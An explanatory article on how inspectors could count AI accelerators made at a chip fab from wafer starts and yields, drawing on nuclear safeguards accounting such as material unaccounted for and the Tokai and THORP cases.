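# Counting AI accelerators at the fab from wafer starts and die yield

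## How a wafer becomes accelerators, and why inspectors would count them

Fab accounting is a proposed way of finding out how many AI accelerators a chip factory, or fab, has made. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors designed for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The fab declares how many silicon wafers it started, how many chips fit on each wafer and what share of those chips worked. An inspector multiplies these figures and compares the result with the number of accelerators the manufacturer and its customers report.

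Interest in counting accelerators at the fab comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. Training the largest models takes many thousands of accelerators running together for weeks or months, so states could police limits on training by tracking the hardware, if their count is accurate. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium and plutonium, and they call the gap between the amount that should be in a plant and the amount they find "material unaccounted for". Counting at the fab applies to known fabs; finding secret ones is mostly a job for intelligence agencies. The main real-world case is the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the Chinese company that makes processor chips for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

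The terms Prover and Verifier come from Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to check compliance with rules on training large models. The Prover wants to show that it has kept the rules, and the Verifier checks. For a fab, the Prover may be a company or the state behind it. Shavit assumes that the Prover will cheat if it gains by doing so and can still appear compliant. Such a company would keep its published figures consistent with each other and look for a figure that nobody else can check.

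### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern plants, enters the line. Fabs usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month. The wafers travel in sealed boxes of up to 25, and the line's software logs each wafer under its own identifier. The fab's operator holds this log. An operator that makes chips to other companies' designs, as SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC do, is called a foundry.

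For the next few months, the wafer passes repeatedly through the same groups of machines. One machine lays down a thin film. A lithography machine projects the pattern for a single layer through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film, implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. An advanced chip has dozens of these layers. The lithography machine prints the same design many times side by side. Each complete copy occupies a die site, and the rectangle of silicon that a saw later cuts from the site is a die.

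The masks determine which chip is made on a wafer, so a foundry can tell from its own log which wafers carry accelerator dies and which carry other products from the same line, such as phone processors. An inspector who sees only the monthly total of wafer starts cannot tell them apart. Engineers also scrap wafers that break or go through a faulty step. The share of started wafers that reaches the end of the line is called the line yield, and only the foundry has the records behind it.

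The finished wafer then goes to wafer test, where fine needles touch the contacts of every die and run a test programme, normally supplied by the chip's designer. This produces a map of the result at each site, and the share of sites that pass is the die yield. A single stray particle can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to be hit, so accelerator dies, which are among the largest chips made, tend to yield worse than phone chips from the same line. The foundry may run the test itself or send the wafers to a contract test house, but the designer generally gets the map either way. Foundry customers commonly pay by the wafer rather than by the working die, which gives the designer a commercial reason to keep its own yield figures.

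After a saw cuts the wafer into dies (dicing), binning sorts them into grades by speed, power draw and number of working cores. The designer sets the limits of each grade. It may switch off the defective parts of an imperfect die and sell it in a cheaper product (a salvaged die). Designers can also keep a stock of good dies, called a die bank, and package them months later.

Packaging turns dies into accelerators. A packaging house, which may be the foundry itself, mounts one or more compute dies beside stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from a separate manufacturer. The packaging house knows how many dies and memory stacks came in and how many packages went out. In final test, a machine runs each package under power, and the share that works is the assembly yield. The working packages are finished accelerators, which are then tracked in the designer's sales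 records.

The foundry, the designer and the packaging house each hold part of the record, and the memory supplier has its own count of the stacks it sold. Agreement between these records is stronger evidence for an inspector when the companies are under different governments. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea, so companies under several governments would have to agree on a false count. Huawei and SMIC answer to the same government, so a match between their records is much weaker evidence.

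### The basic formula

Put together, the steps give the number of accelerators that a batch of wafers produces:

**accelerators = wafers started × line yield × die sites per wafer × die yield × assembly yield ÷ dies per accelerator**

A hypothetical fab starts 10,000 wafers, each with 60 die sites. Line yield is 95%, die yield is 50%, assembly yield is 90%, and each accelerator contains two dies. The fab finishes 9,500 wafers, which hold 570,000 dies. Of these, 285,000 pass wafer test, enough for 142,500 packages, of which 128,250 work.

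Each yield is a ratio of two counts, so the formula is true by definition and any error comes from its inputs. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a 10% error in any one of them produces a 10% error in the answer. If the true die yield in the example were 55% and the fab declared 50%, the real output would be 141,075 accelerators, 12,825 more than the declaration implies, from the same wafers.

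An inspector can count wafers, calculate the die sites per wafer from the sizes of the die and the wafer, and open one package to count the dies in it. Die yield is much harder for an outsider to check, because working and dead dies generally look alike, and telling them apart takes an electrical test with a programme that the Prover's side wrote.

The formula also applies to a batch of wafers rather than a calendar month. Wafers that start in January leave the fab in spring, so if the foundry is adding capacity, an inspector who divides April's output by April's starts will get a yield that is too low. Storing dies in die banks before packaging lengthens the delay further.

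### What inspectors would do at the fab

The case for counting at the fab rests on a weakness in every scheme that inspects chips later on. Under Shavit's plan accelerators would log traces of their own activity, and inspectors would examine a random sample for signs of a forbidden training run. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a slight variant of Shavit's formula for the size of that sample. Leaving out the term for how often inspectors repeat the exercise, it is

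**n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)**

where N is the number of chips on the register, M the number that a violation would need, and p the chance of drawing at least one of the offending chips. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, a rough figure from 2023. With a register of a million chips, M at the low end and p at 90%, the inspectors need to examine only about 230 chips. That is remarkably cheap. But it works only for chips on the register. If the Prover kept its 10,000 chips off the list, inspectors could examine every chip on it and find nothing wrong.

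Shavit proposes a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the fab. He thought it might be "relatively straightforward" to determine how many cutting-edge chips the world makes by monitoring production lines, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer. A consortium of governments would monitor each plant, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its members. He mentions continuous video of key machines as one possibility. Dicing and packaging are spread across more sites, so wafers and then dies would stay in secure custody until each chip reached its owner and its unique number entered the directory. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing.

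Shavit gives no margin of error for the total. He is optimistic because there are so few plants, which is a good reason to think that monitoring them would be affordable but has little bearing on how exact the count would be.

Baker describes the mechanics in more detail in an appendix, which he offers as an illustration, not a policy recommendation. A state could make accelerators secretly by understating the output of declared machines, running undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or building an undeclared fab. To detect understated output, he suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring the exits, a practice with precedents in nuclear arms control. He also suggests that inspectors compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms.

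These measures are much better at catching hidden wafers than hidden yield. An instrument on an etching machine registers a wafer whether half or two-thirds of its dies work, and chemical purchases also rise with the number of wafers. Monitoring exits comes closest to catching hidden yield, because good dies have to leave the fab, but inspectors would need a way to tell a crate of rejects from a crate of working dies falsely labeled as rejects.

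Baker judges that the instruments appear capable of detecting each attempted violation with a probability of at least 90% when combined with his checks for undeclared machines, sample inspections for diverted chips and a waiting period before owners may destroy old chips. He does not derive the figure, and it is hard to use without a size for the violation, since a million hidden accelerators are much easier to catch than 10,000. He acknowledges in a footnote that inspectors must tolerate less error on each part of the problem than they do overall, because the errors add up, but he sets no value for either. His cost estimates also assume that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

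A cruder approach is to estimate the most a plant could make. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could bound a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Inspectors would also check the kind of machine, since the most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Such a bound is hard to fake, because the machines are enormous and ASML knows where it sent them. It is also loose, because a plant may run below capacity and much of its output may be phone chips. Counting EUV machines would not work for SMIC, which has made Ascend dies with older lithography equipment. Wasil and colleagues give no error estimate for the bound, and the evasion they list against fab inspections is hiding manufacturing capability, which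 does not cover a Prover that is honest about its machines but lies about its yield.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which key plants along the supply chain would register with a central body and firms would document every transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, audit inventories and interview employees to confirm that capacity is as claimed and that there is no unauthorised production or distribution. They rate the feasibility of such inspections as high and think they could begin within a year. They also assume an opponent prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

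Interviews may be the most promising item on their list for checking yield. Engineers in a fab work on yield every day, and if the declared figure were false, quite a few of them would have to know. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely heavily on human sources for similar reasons. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence make up three of their six layers of verification, and all three would help in the search for hidden stocks of chips, though the paper calls their effectiveness unclear. For whistleblowers, it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay, and a state with a strong security service can do a good deal to enforce loyalty.

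Some proposals would use the count to enforce limits on production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes inspections that hold a fab to a maximum number of chips, or to authorised designs only. Under a cap, an undercount could let a fab exceed the limit. Article VI of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers chip production. The notes to that article suggest first monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. Including memory makes sense because every accelerator of a given model takes a fixed number of stacks, and a tally of stacks does not depend on die yield. The notes call monitoring existing production "quite feasible", with China's emerging domestic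 supply chain as a caveat. If monitoring proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips, which would still require checking that plants had shut down or were making only other kinds of chip.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals of this type. Six include some tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections. In the regime they consider technically sufficient today, inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored facility, and any fab where this is impossible stops production. They argue that chip tracking, unlike the search for hidden data centres, still works as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Satellites, by their account, reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A registered chip is no harder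 to follow when a violation requires fewer chips.

That argument needs every chip to have an entry, but a chip has no identity when its wafer starts. It usually gets one at test, when a machine burns an electronic chip ID into the die. Before then, the Verifier has only a wafer count and an expected yield. The Prover could report a good die as dead and keep it out of the register, so tracking does have a minimum diversion it can detect, set by the uncertainty in the yield. In the invented fab above, five percentage points of die yield came to 12,825 accelerators, more than both Baker's lower figure for a serious violation and the number at which satellite detection becomes difficult.

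A real Prover might be able to understate its yield by fifteen points rather than five, or a good inspector might limit it to one. The question is how large the hidden margin could be for a fab that has declared its wafers, die size and yields. The hidden margin is the number of accelerators that could exist beyond those declared without contradicting any figure the Verifier can check.

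## How nuclear inspectors balance material

The closest precedent for a hidden margin comes from plants that handle plutonium. Much of the plutonium is in solutions and powders, which cannot be counted, and every measurement of it has some error. To make sure none of it goes into weapons, the IAEA has had to work out how much could leave a plant while the books still looked right. It does this by giving every entry in the books a margin of error.

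### The balance equation

For a defined part of a plant, over a fixed period, the inspectors calculate

**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

MUF is material unaccounted for. The first three terms make up the book inventory, the amount that should be there, and the closing inventory is the amount the plant's staff find when they check. "Receipts" and "shipments" are shorthand for every kind of increase and decrease, all of which the IAEA includes in the 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary. Plutonium that decays or leaves as measured waste is therefore counted with the shipments.

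Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 310 kg in its tanks and stores at the end. It should have 350 kg according to its records, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. MUF is negative when staff find more than the records show.

Inspectors balance material within a defined part of the plant called a material balance area. Staff must be able to measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when necessary, everything inside it. A large plant usually has several areas, which helps to locate a loss. A state can also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors then check what enters and leaves that step, a compromise that chipmakers would probably want too.

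The period runs from one physical inventory to the next, commonly a year. To take the inventory, staff clean out the process equipment, then list and measure all the material in the area. This takes about a week at a large plant. Inspectors arrive at the same time or soon afterwards, check the list against the books, and measure a sample of the material themselves. One period's closing inventory is the next one's opening inventory, so an operator who overstates it by 10 kg lowers this year's MUF by 10 kg and raises next year's by the same amount. Inspectors therefore also track the running total of MUF over several years.

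The IAEA distinguishes two main ways to hide a theft from the balance. An operator can falsify the records, for example by declaring that a container still holds plutonium that has been removed. Inspectors can catch this by measuring the container. Or the operator can take the plutonium, keep accurate records, and let the loss appear in MUF, hoping inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF", and it leaves no false entry to find. An operator can also shrink a suspicious MUF by overstating how much plutonium left as waste, unless inspectors measure the waste independently. A fab could similarly hide diverted dies by overstating how many it rejected.

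### Random and systematic error

The largest theft that could go unnoticed within the material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on how large the measurement errors are and how they add up. A random error varies between repeated measurements, sometimes high and sometimes low. A systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale, stays the same throughout a series of measurements.

Suppose a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg, with a random error of 1%, or 0.2 kg, on each batch. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of batches. The error on the year's total is 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg, or 0.05%. If the 1% error is instead systematic, and every batch reads 1% too high, the total is 80 kg too high. Measuring 4,000 batches of 2 kg would cut the random error by about two-thirds but leave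 the systematic error at 80 kg.

Recalibrating the instrument helps if each calibration's error is independent of the others. Twelve such calibrations a year would reduce the 80 kg to about 23 kg. An error in the reference standard, however, recurs in every calibration. Some bias also cancels when the same instrument measures receipts and shipments, but a plant that receives plutonium in dissolved fuel and ships it as a purified product has to measure the two differently.

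Inspectors combine the errors of the four terms to get sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that MUF would have if nothing were missing. When the four errors are independent,

**σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)**

An operator who wanted to hide a theft would have a reason to exaggerate these measurement errors, so the inspectors need their own estimates. According to ESARDA, the European Safeguards Research and Development Association, the IAEA has a database of its own verification measurements going back more than 30 years, each paired with the value the state declared. Its evaluators use the differences to estimate the random and systematic parts of the error. The IAEA also publishes target values for the accuracy a competent laboratory should reach.

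The IAEA has expected errors for closing the material balance of a whole plant, based on operating experience from the 1970s. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The expected error is 4% for separate stores of scrap and 25% for waste. Scrap and waste, which have the largest errors, are also the easiest materials to misdescribe.

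### How large a loss the test can catch

The inspectors use sigma-MUF to set a threshold and investigate if MUF exceeds it. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing is missing, MUF follows a normal distribution centred on zero and exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so they set the threshold at 1.645 times sigma-MUF.

If someone takes an amount L, the whole distribution shifts up by L. To catch the loss 95% of the time, the inspectors need only 5% of the shifted distribution to fall below the threshold, so its centre must lie a further 1.645σ above it:

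**L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ**

The standard example is a reprocessing plant that handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At the IAEA's expected error of 1%, sigma is 80 kg. The threshold is about 132 kg, and a loss over the year has to reach about 263 kg before inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting it. That is about 33 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, the approximate amount of plutonium from which it cannot rule out a nuclear explosive. The 40 kg loss in the earlier example is five significant quantities but only half of one sigma, so it would probably go undetected.

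The chance of an alarm rises slowly with the size of the loss:

| Plutonium missing over the year | Chance that MUF exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 200 kg | 80% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The annual balance barely helps inspectors detect the theft of one significant quantity, because they are almost as likely to raise the alarm at a plant where nothing has been stolen.

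Lowering the threshold would reduce the detectable loss only modestly, and a large reduction requires a smaller sigma. In the conference paper *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argued that the IAEA should accept more false alarms, since the public had come to tolerate them at airports after September 11, 2001. Even a false-alarm rate of 20% would only bring the detectable loss at this plant down to about 199 kg, which is still 25 significant quantities. In practice there is pressure to keep the rate low, because each false alarm amounts to a suspicion against a government. The IAEA gives 1% as a typical rate, which would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

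The IAEA rules of the 1960s, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, were looser. A state had to report missing material only when the amount exceeded the normal operating losses that the IAEA had accepted as characteristic of the plant. Such a rule gives the operator an incentive to establish a high rate of loss early on, though it might appeal to a chip inspector because every fab has a characteristic scrap rate.

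### Miller's criticism

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this arithmetic to criticize the whole system in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. As Lyman recounts it, Miller considered large plants that handle plutonium in bulk, particularly the reprocessing plant that Japan planned at Rokkasho. He calculated that, with an error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest loss the IAEA could expect to detect there was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. (The small difference from 263 kg implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes.) Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. He also thought that goal was a reasonable standard for the system, because national authorities need similarly strict accounts to detect theft by their own staff.

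A loss of 246 kg would trigger the alarm 95% of the time, and inspectors would miss smaller thefts more often. Lyman misreads the figure slightly when he writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. A measured shortfall of half that size would already be unusual enough to trigger the alarm. Lyman's error does not weaken Miller's conclusion.

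The IAEA had already acknowledged the gap by using a looser standard alongside the 8 kg goal. This standard, the accountancy verification goal, was based on what measurement could achieve at a given plant. By 1991 the IAEA had dropped the term from its criteria. Lyman notes that some people took this as a tightening of standards, but suspects that it hid an embarrassing number. The gap is still visible in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, which includes both the 1% error for reprocessing and the aim of being able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the balance period.

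### Near-real-time accountancy

A month before Miller's paper appeared, James Lovett argued in Physics and Society (1990), a newsletter of the American Physical Society, that better accounting could close the gap. Lovett, a former IAEA official, had coordinated the agency's research on reprocessing. He agreed that safeguards on reprocessing plants were not effective at the time, but he thought the remaining obstacles were mostly political and blamed the IAEA for a lack of interest.

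Lovett's first complaint was that the IAEA used outdated measurement errors. Its goal for a large plant was 250 kg, based on what instruments could do in the late 1960s. Specialists now thought errors of 0.2% to 0.4% were attainable, and at 0.3% the goal would fall to 75 kg. The IAEA had decided in the mid-1980s not to update the goal, arguing that a tighter one would penalise operators for measuring well.

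His larger proposal was to close the balance every few days instead of once a year, a practice called near-real-time accountancy. Cleaning out a plant every week is impractical, but most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant sits in storage tanks between the process steps. Staff can measure the volume and concentration in those tanks while the plant runs, and estimate the rest from the concentration of the solution entering the process.

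Shorter periods help because less material passes through in each one. Over 50 working weeks, an 8-tonne plant handles 160 kg a week. A 1% error on that is 1.6 kg, so the detectable loss is 3.29 times 1.6, or 5.3 kg, which is less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. But 50 tests a year at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year even if no material were missing. To keep the rate at 5% for the whole year, inspectors would have to raise the weekly threshold to about 3.1σ, which would raise the detectable loss to about 7.6 kg. That is still under 8 kg, but the calculation leaves out the error in measuring the tanks. Lovett cites a published estimate by Gupta and Bicking that also assumes a 1% error and puts the detectable loss at 18 kg for a theft within one week.

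A thief could also take 160 g a week and have a significant quantity after 50 weeks without any single balance looking odd. Adding up the weekly balances helps if their errors are independent, but if the 1% is a systematic error that lasts all year, the sum has the original sigma of 80 kg.

Lovett's remedy was a statistical method called Page's test, which looks for a change in the slope of the running total of MUF. A constant bias makes the total rise or fall in a straight line, while a theft that begins in June changes the slope. Gupta and Bicking put the detectable loss over a year at 24 kg. Lovett expected that cutting the error to 0.3% would lower it to nearly 8 kg, though he admitted that the extrapolation was not strictly correct. The test can't distinguish a constant bias from a theft that starts on the plant's first day and continues at a constant rate, because both produce a straight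 line.

Critics could still find much to object to even if Lovett's system worked. Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* claimed that near-real-time accountancy at Rokkasho would miss the theft of tens of kilograms of plutonium a year. Gupta and Bicking's figure of 24 kg, which was optimistic by the standards of the time, is three significant quantities. The two sides disagree less about the amount than about whether it is acceptable.

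### Tokai and THORP

Most of the record of real plants since 1990 comes from Lyman, who writes as a critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists. His account suggests that the formula favors the operators because it leaves out material that nobody has measured properly.

In 1988 a plant at Tokai in Japan began making reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Fine powder stuck to the equipment, and staff could not remove it for the annual inventory. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, on a system to measure this holdup in place, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was powder in the equipment, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude with 95% confidence that a significant quantity was missing. It wanted PNC to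 cut open the sealed enclosures and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

Scrap at Tokai raised a similar problem. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in it at 100 to 150 kg. The measurement error for heavily contaminated pieces was 10% to 50%, compared with the IAEA's 4% standard. With a 10% error, the smallest detectable loss from scrap containing 150 kg of plutonium is about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. Throughput and the frequency of the balance don't affect this figure.

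The reprocessing plant at Tokai had trouble with its receipts. The shipper-receiver difference is the amount the sender declares minus the amount the receiver measures. For spent fuel, the sender's figure is an estimate, since nobody can measure the plutonium accurately until the plant has dissolved the fuel. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the reactors were supposed to have sent, nearly 3% of everything it had processed. A few months later the government reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal cladding, and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. They may well be right, but the government produced them after the fact and had an interest in keeping the unexplained part small.

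The most awkward case for near-real-time accountancy is THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. In 2001 its operator, BNFL, and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, described the method as fully operational there. In February 2005 an audit put the plutonium MUF at Sellafield at 29.6 kg, and BNFL defended THORP's measurement systems as the most advanced in the world. In May the public learned that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel inside the plant for months. About 83 cubic metres had escaped, containing roughly 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (nearly 24 significant quantities). Nothing was stolen, but the leak is a fair test of how soon the accounts would register a real loss, and they took about eight months.

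The accounts did reveal the leak before the plant's safety instruments, several of which were not working. BNFL's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper-receiver difference in March 2005, and staff confirmed the leak a month later. The leak's location may also partly excuse the method. The pipe fed one of the tanks where the plant first measures what it has received, so solution could leak out before it was recorded, but a thief could take material from the same spot. Lyman found no sign that the Euratom inspectors noticed any earlier, although they had access to the operator's data and ran their own statistical tests. BNFL's review afterwards described the accounts as a tool for overall balances that was never meant to track material in near real time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2001 claim.

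### Cameras, seals and surprise visits

Accountancy alone cannot reliably detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, so the IAEA adds containment and surveillance, which means seals on tanks and valves and cameras on the routes by which material could leave. These measures do not depend on sigma-MUF. The plutonium has to pass through some door or pipe, and a camera there works equally well whether the plant handles one tonne a year or eight. But a camera does not measure material, so it can only support the claim that nothing left by a known route. If it fails for a week, inspectors have to rely on the material balance again.

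At fuel fabrication plants the IAEA also uses short-notice random inspections. The operator reports production data almost as they arise, before it knows whether an inspector will come to check them, so it has little time to adjust the records to fit a visit. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once, so that operators cannot move material between plants for the day of the count.

All of this works best when the operator cooperates. Lyman quotes the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho, which named full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important reason the safeguards succeeded. He also notes that the IAEA shares its laboratory there with the operator to save money. Sharing may do no harm in Japan, but it would be more worrying in a state that the inspectors suspected of cheating.

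### When inspectors can count

Most nuclear sites avoid the sigma problem. At a reactor or a fuel store, the material stays sealed inside separate objects such as fuel assemblies, each with its own identity. The IAEA calls such a site an item facility, in contrast to a bulk handling facility, where material flows as liquid, gas or powder. Inspectors at an item facility count the objects, check their identifying marks, measure some of them without opening them, and confirm that they are intact. MUF should be exactly zero. If inspectors find 399 assemblies in a pool that should hold 400, they don't need to calculate a threshold. Either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing, and the inspectors have to find out which.

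When inspectors count whole items, an operator cannot hide a theft in measurement error, but it can replace a real assembly with a dummy, so inspectors also test a sample of the items.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's verification tools, including item counting, with possible counterparts for AI. Krawec suggests that data centres could file a version of the IAEA's physical inventory listing that includes every chip, server and memory unit. The counting itself is not difficult, but she rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now because it needs an international body with the power to demand the lists. The proposal begins with hardware already installed in data centres, so it has the same blind spot as Shavit's chip register.

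A fab resembles an item facility at both ends, since wafers and finished accelerators can be counted individually. The number of accelerators per wafer depends on the die yield, which the operator knows but the inspector may have to estimate. At a reprocessing plant, even the operator cannot measure the plutonium exactly, so a thief and an inspector face much of the same uncertainty. At a fab, both could in principle work from an exact count, at least of wafers.

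## Counting wafers from start to shipment

Wafers are much easier to account for than plutonium because they do not decay or stick to the inside of pipes, and each one normally carries an identification code laser-engraved near its edge. Inspectors can take the number of wafers that entered a fab and subtract those that left and those still inside. The result should be exactly zero, as it would be for fuel assemblies at a reactor.

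### The wafer balance

For a whole fab over a fixed period, the balance is

**unaccounted wafers = opening stock + blanks received − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing stock**

Blanks are bare wafers from a silicon supplier. "Stock" covers blanks in the store, wafers in process on the line, and finished wafers awaiting shipment. A hypothetical fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month might report these figures for a year:

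| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock: blanks | 4,000 |
| Opening stock: in process | 15,000 |
| Opening stock: finished | 2,000 |
| Blanks received | 61,000 |
| Shipped | 56,500 |
| Scrapped | 3,000 |
| Closing stock: blanks | 5,000 |
| Closing stock: in process | 15,000 |
| Closing stock: finished | 2,500 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **0** |

The table does not list wafer starts, but we can calculate them from the blank wafer counts as 4,000 + 61,000 − 5,000 = 60,000. Staff scrapped 3,000 of those wafers, so the line yield was 95%.

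If inspectors found only 2,400 finished wafers in the store, 100 would be missing and someone would have to find them. The inspectors would not need a MUF threshold to decide whether the gap mattered. With the die and assembly yields from the first example, a finished wafer produces 60 × 50% × 90% ÷ 2 = 13.5 accelerators, so the missing wafers could produce 1,350 accelerators.

A remainder of zero does not prove that the entries are true. If staff recorded 1,200 good wafers as scrap, the declared line yield would fall from 95% to 93%, the remainder would still be zero, and the Prover would have enough wafers for 16,200 accelerators.

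SMIC publishes part of such a balance. According to SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026), the company produced 10,126,337 wafers in 2025, sold 9,696,824 and had 1,596,016 in stock at the end of the year, 36.8% more than a year earlier. Production exceeded sales by 429,513 wafers, which matches the rise in stock as closely as the rounded percentage allows. This match is weak evidence, because all the figures come from SMIC, which could calculate any one of them from the other two. The figures also cover only finished wafers, so an inspector would need starts, scrap and wafers in process to work out the line yield.

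### What counts as a start

Many of the wafers that go through a fab's machines never become chips. Before engineers run product wafers through a machine, they run test wafers (also called monitor, dummy or non-product wafers) to check that it deposits the right thickness of film or sheds no particles. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), written by members of an industry research consortium, describes these wafers as almost the same quality as production wafers. At the time, automated systems moved and tracked product wafers, while staff handled test wafers manually with minimal tracking. The article recommended giving each test wafer a permanent code and tracking it in the same software as product wafers. It recommended this to save money, but inspectors would want the same tracking.

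The number of test wafers varies widely. *The move to 300-mm wafers* (Jensch and Thomson, 1998) gives commonly accepted ratios from one test wafer for every six product wafers to three test wafers for every product wafer. Those ratios are old, and a mature plant today may be far below the upper end, but they show how much estimates can differ. At 5,000 product wafers a month, the hypothetical fab would use 833 test wafers at the low ratio and 15,000 at the high one. If a quarter of the test wafers are second-hand, it would buy 5,625 new blanks a month at the low ratio and 16,250 at the high one.

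A Prover at the low end of that range could hide 1,000 product wafers a month, enough for about 12,800 accelerators, by declaring only 4,000 product wafers and about 2,170 test wafers. The declared wafers would require the same 5,625 blanks and give a ratio well inside the 1998 limits. The Prover would still have to account for the declared test wafers, probably as scrap or as shipments for reclaim, so inspectors should ask to see where they went.

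Inspectors can't convert purchases of blank wafers into wafer starts with a fixed ratio, because fabs reuse some blanks and the reclaimed share varies. A reclaim company strips the films from a used wafer, polishes it and sends it back slightly thinner, so the fab can use one purchased blank several times. Jensch and Thomson put the reclaimed share at 25% to 30% of test wafers, and as high as 70% at the best companies. The share can also change quickly. *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, reported that reclaim volumes grew 18% in 2013 while shipments of new silicon were essentially flat. A Prover willing to lose some yield might also print accelerators on reclaimed wafers, and those starts would not show up in a silicon supplier's sales.

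Engineering wafers raise a different problem, because they carry real chips. SMIC describes three stages for a new product. It first makes a small trial batch, and samples from it go through packaging and functional tests. If they pass, the product enters risk production, in which SMIC improves the yield and expands capacity. Mass production follows. A declaration that covered only mass production would leave out working accelerators from both earlier stages. It would also give the Prover a reason to keep a product in risk production as long as possible.

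Some chip designs require bonding two processed wafers into a single stack, so two wafer starts produce one stacked wafer. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* in wafer starts per year, but it uses stacked wafers for fabs that make these designs.

An agreement should probably define a start broadly, as any wafer, new or reclaimed, on which the fab begins to build a chip, whatever the chip is for. Test wafers would go in a separate ledger with their own permanent codes.

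### Why capacity is a poor substitute for starts

The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, defines "wafer starts per month" as a measure of capacity: the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of chip type, die size or yield. The figure therefore doesn't tell an inspector how many wafers a fab started. The survey's 1,433 fabs include 145 research and pilot lines, which a company might leave out of its own total.

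Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, does not give the number of starts either. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SMIC's third quarter, defines it as wafers produced divided by estimated capacity, and puts it at 97.3%. An expanding fab starts more wafers than it finishes, and this ratio misses the extra wafers until they are finished. Capacity is also only an estimate, and a fab's real limit depends on what it makes, because a chip with more layers needs more machine time.

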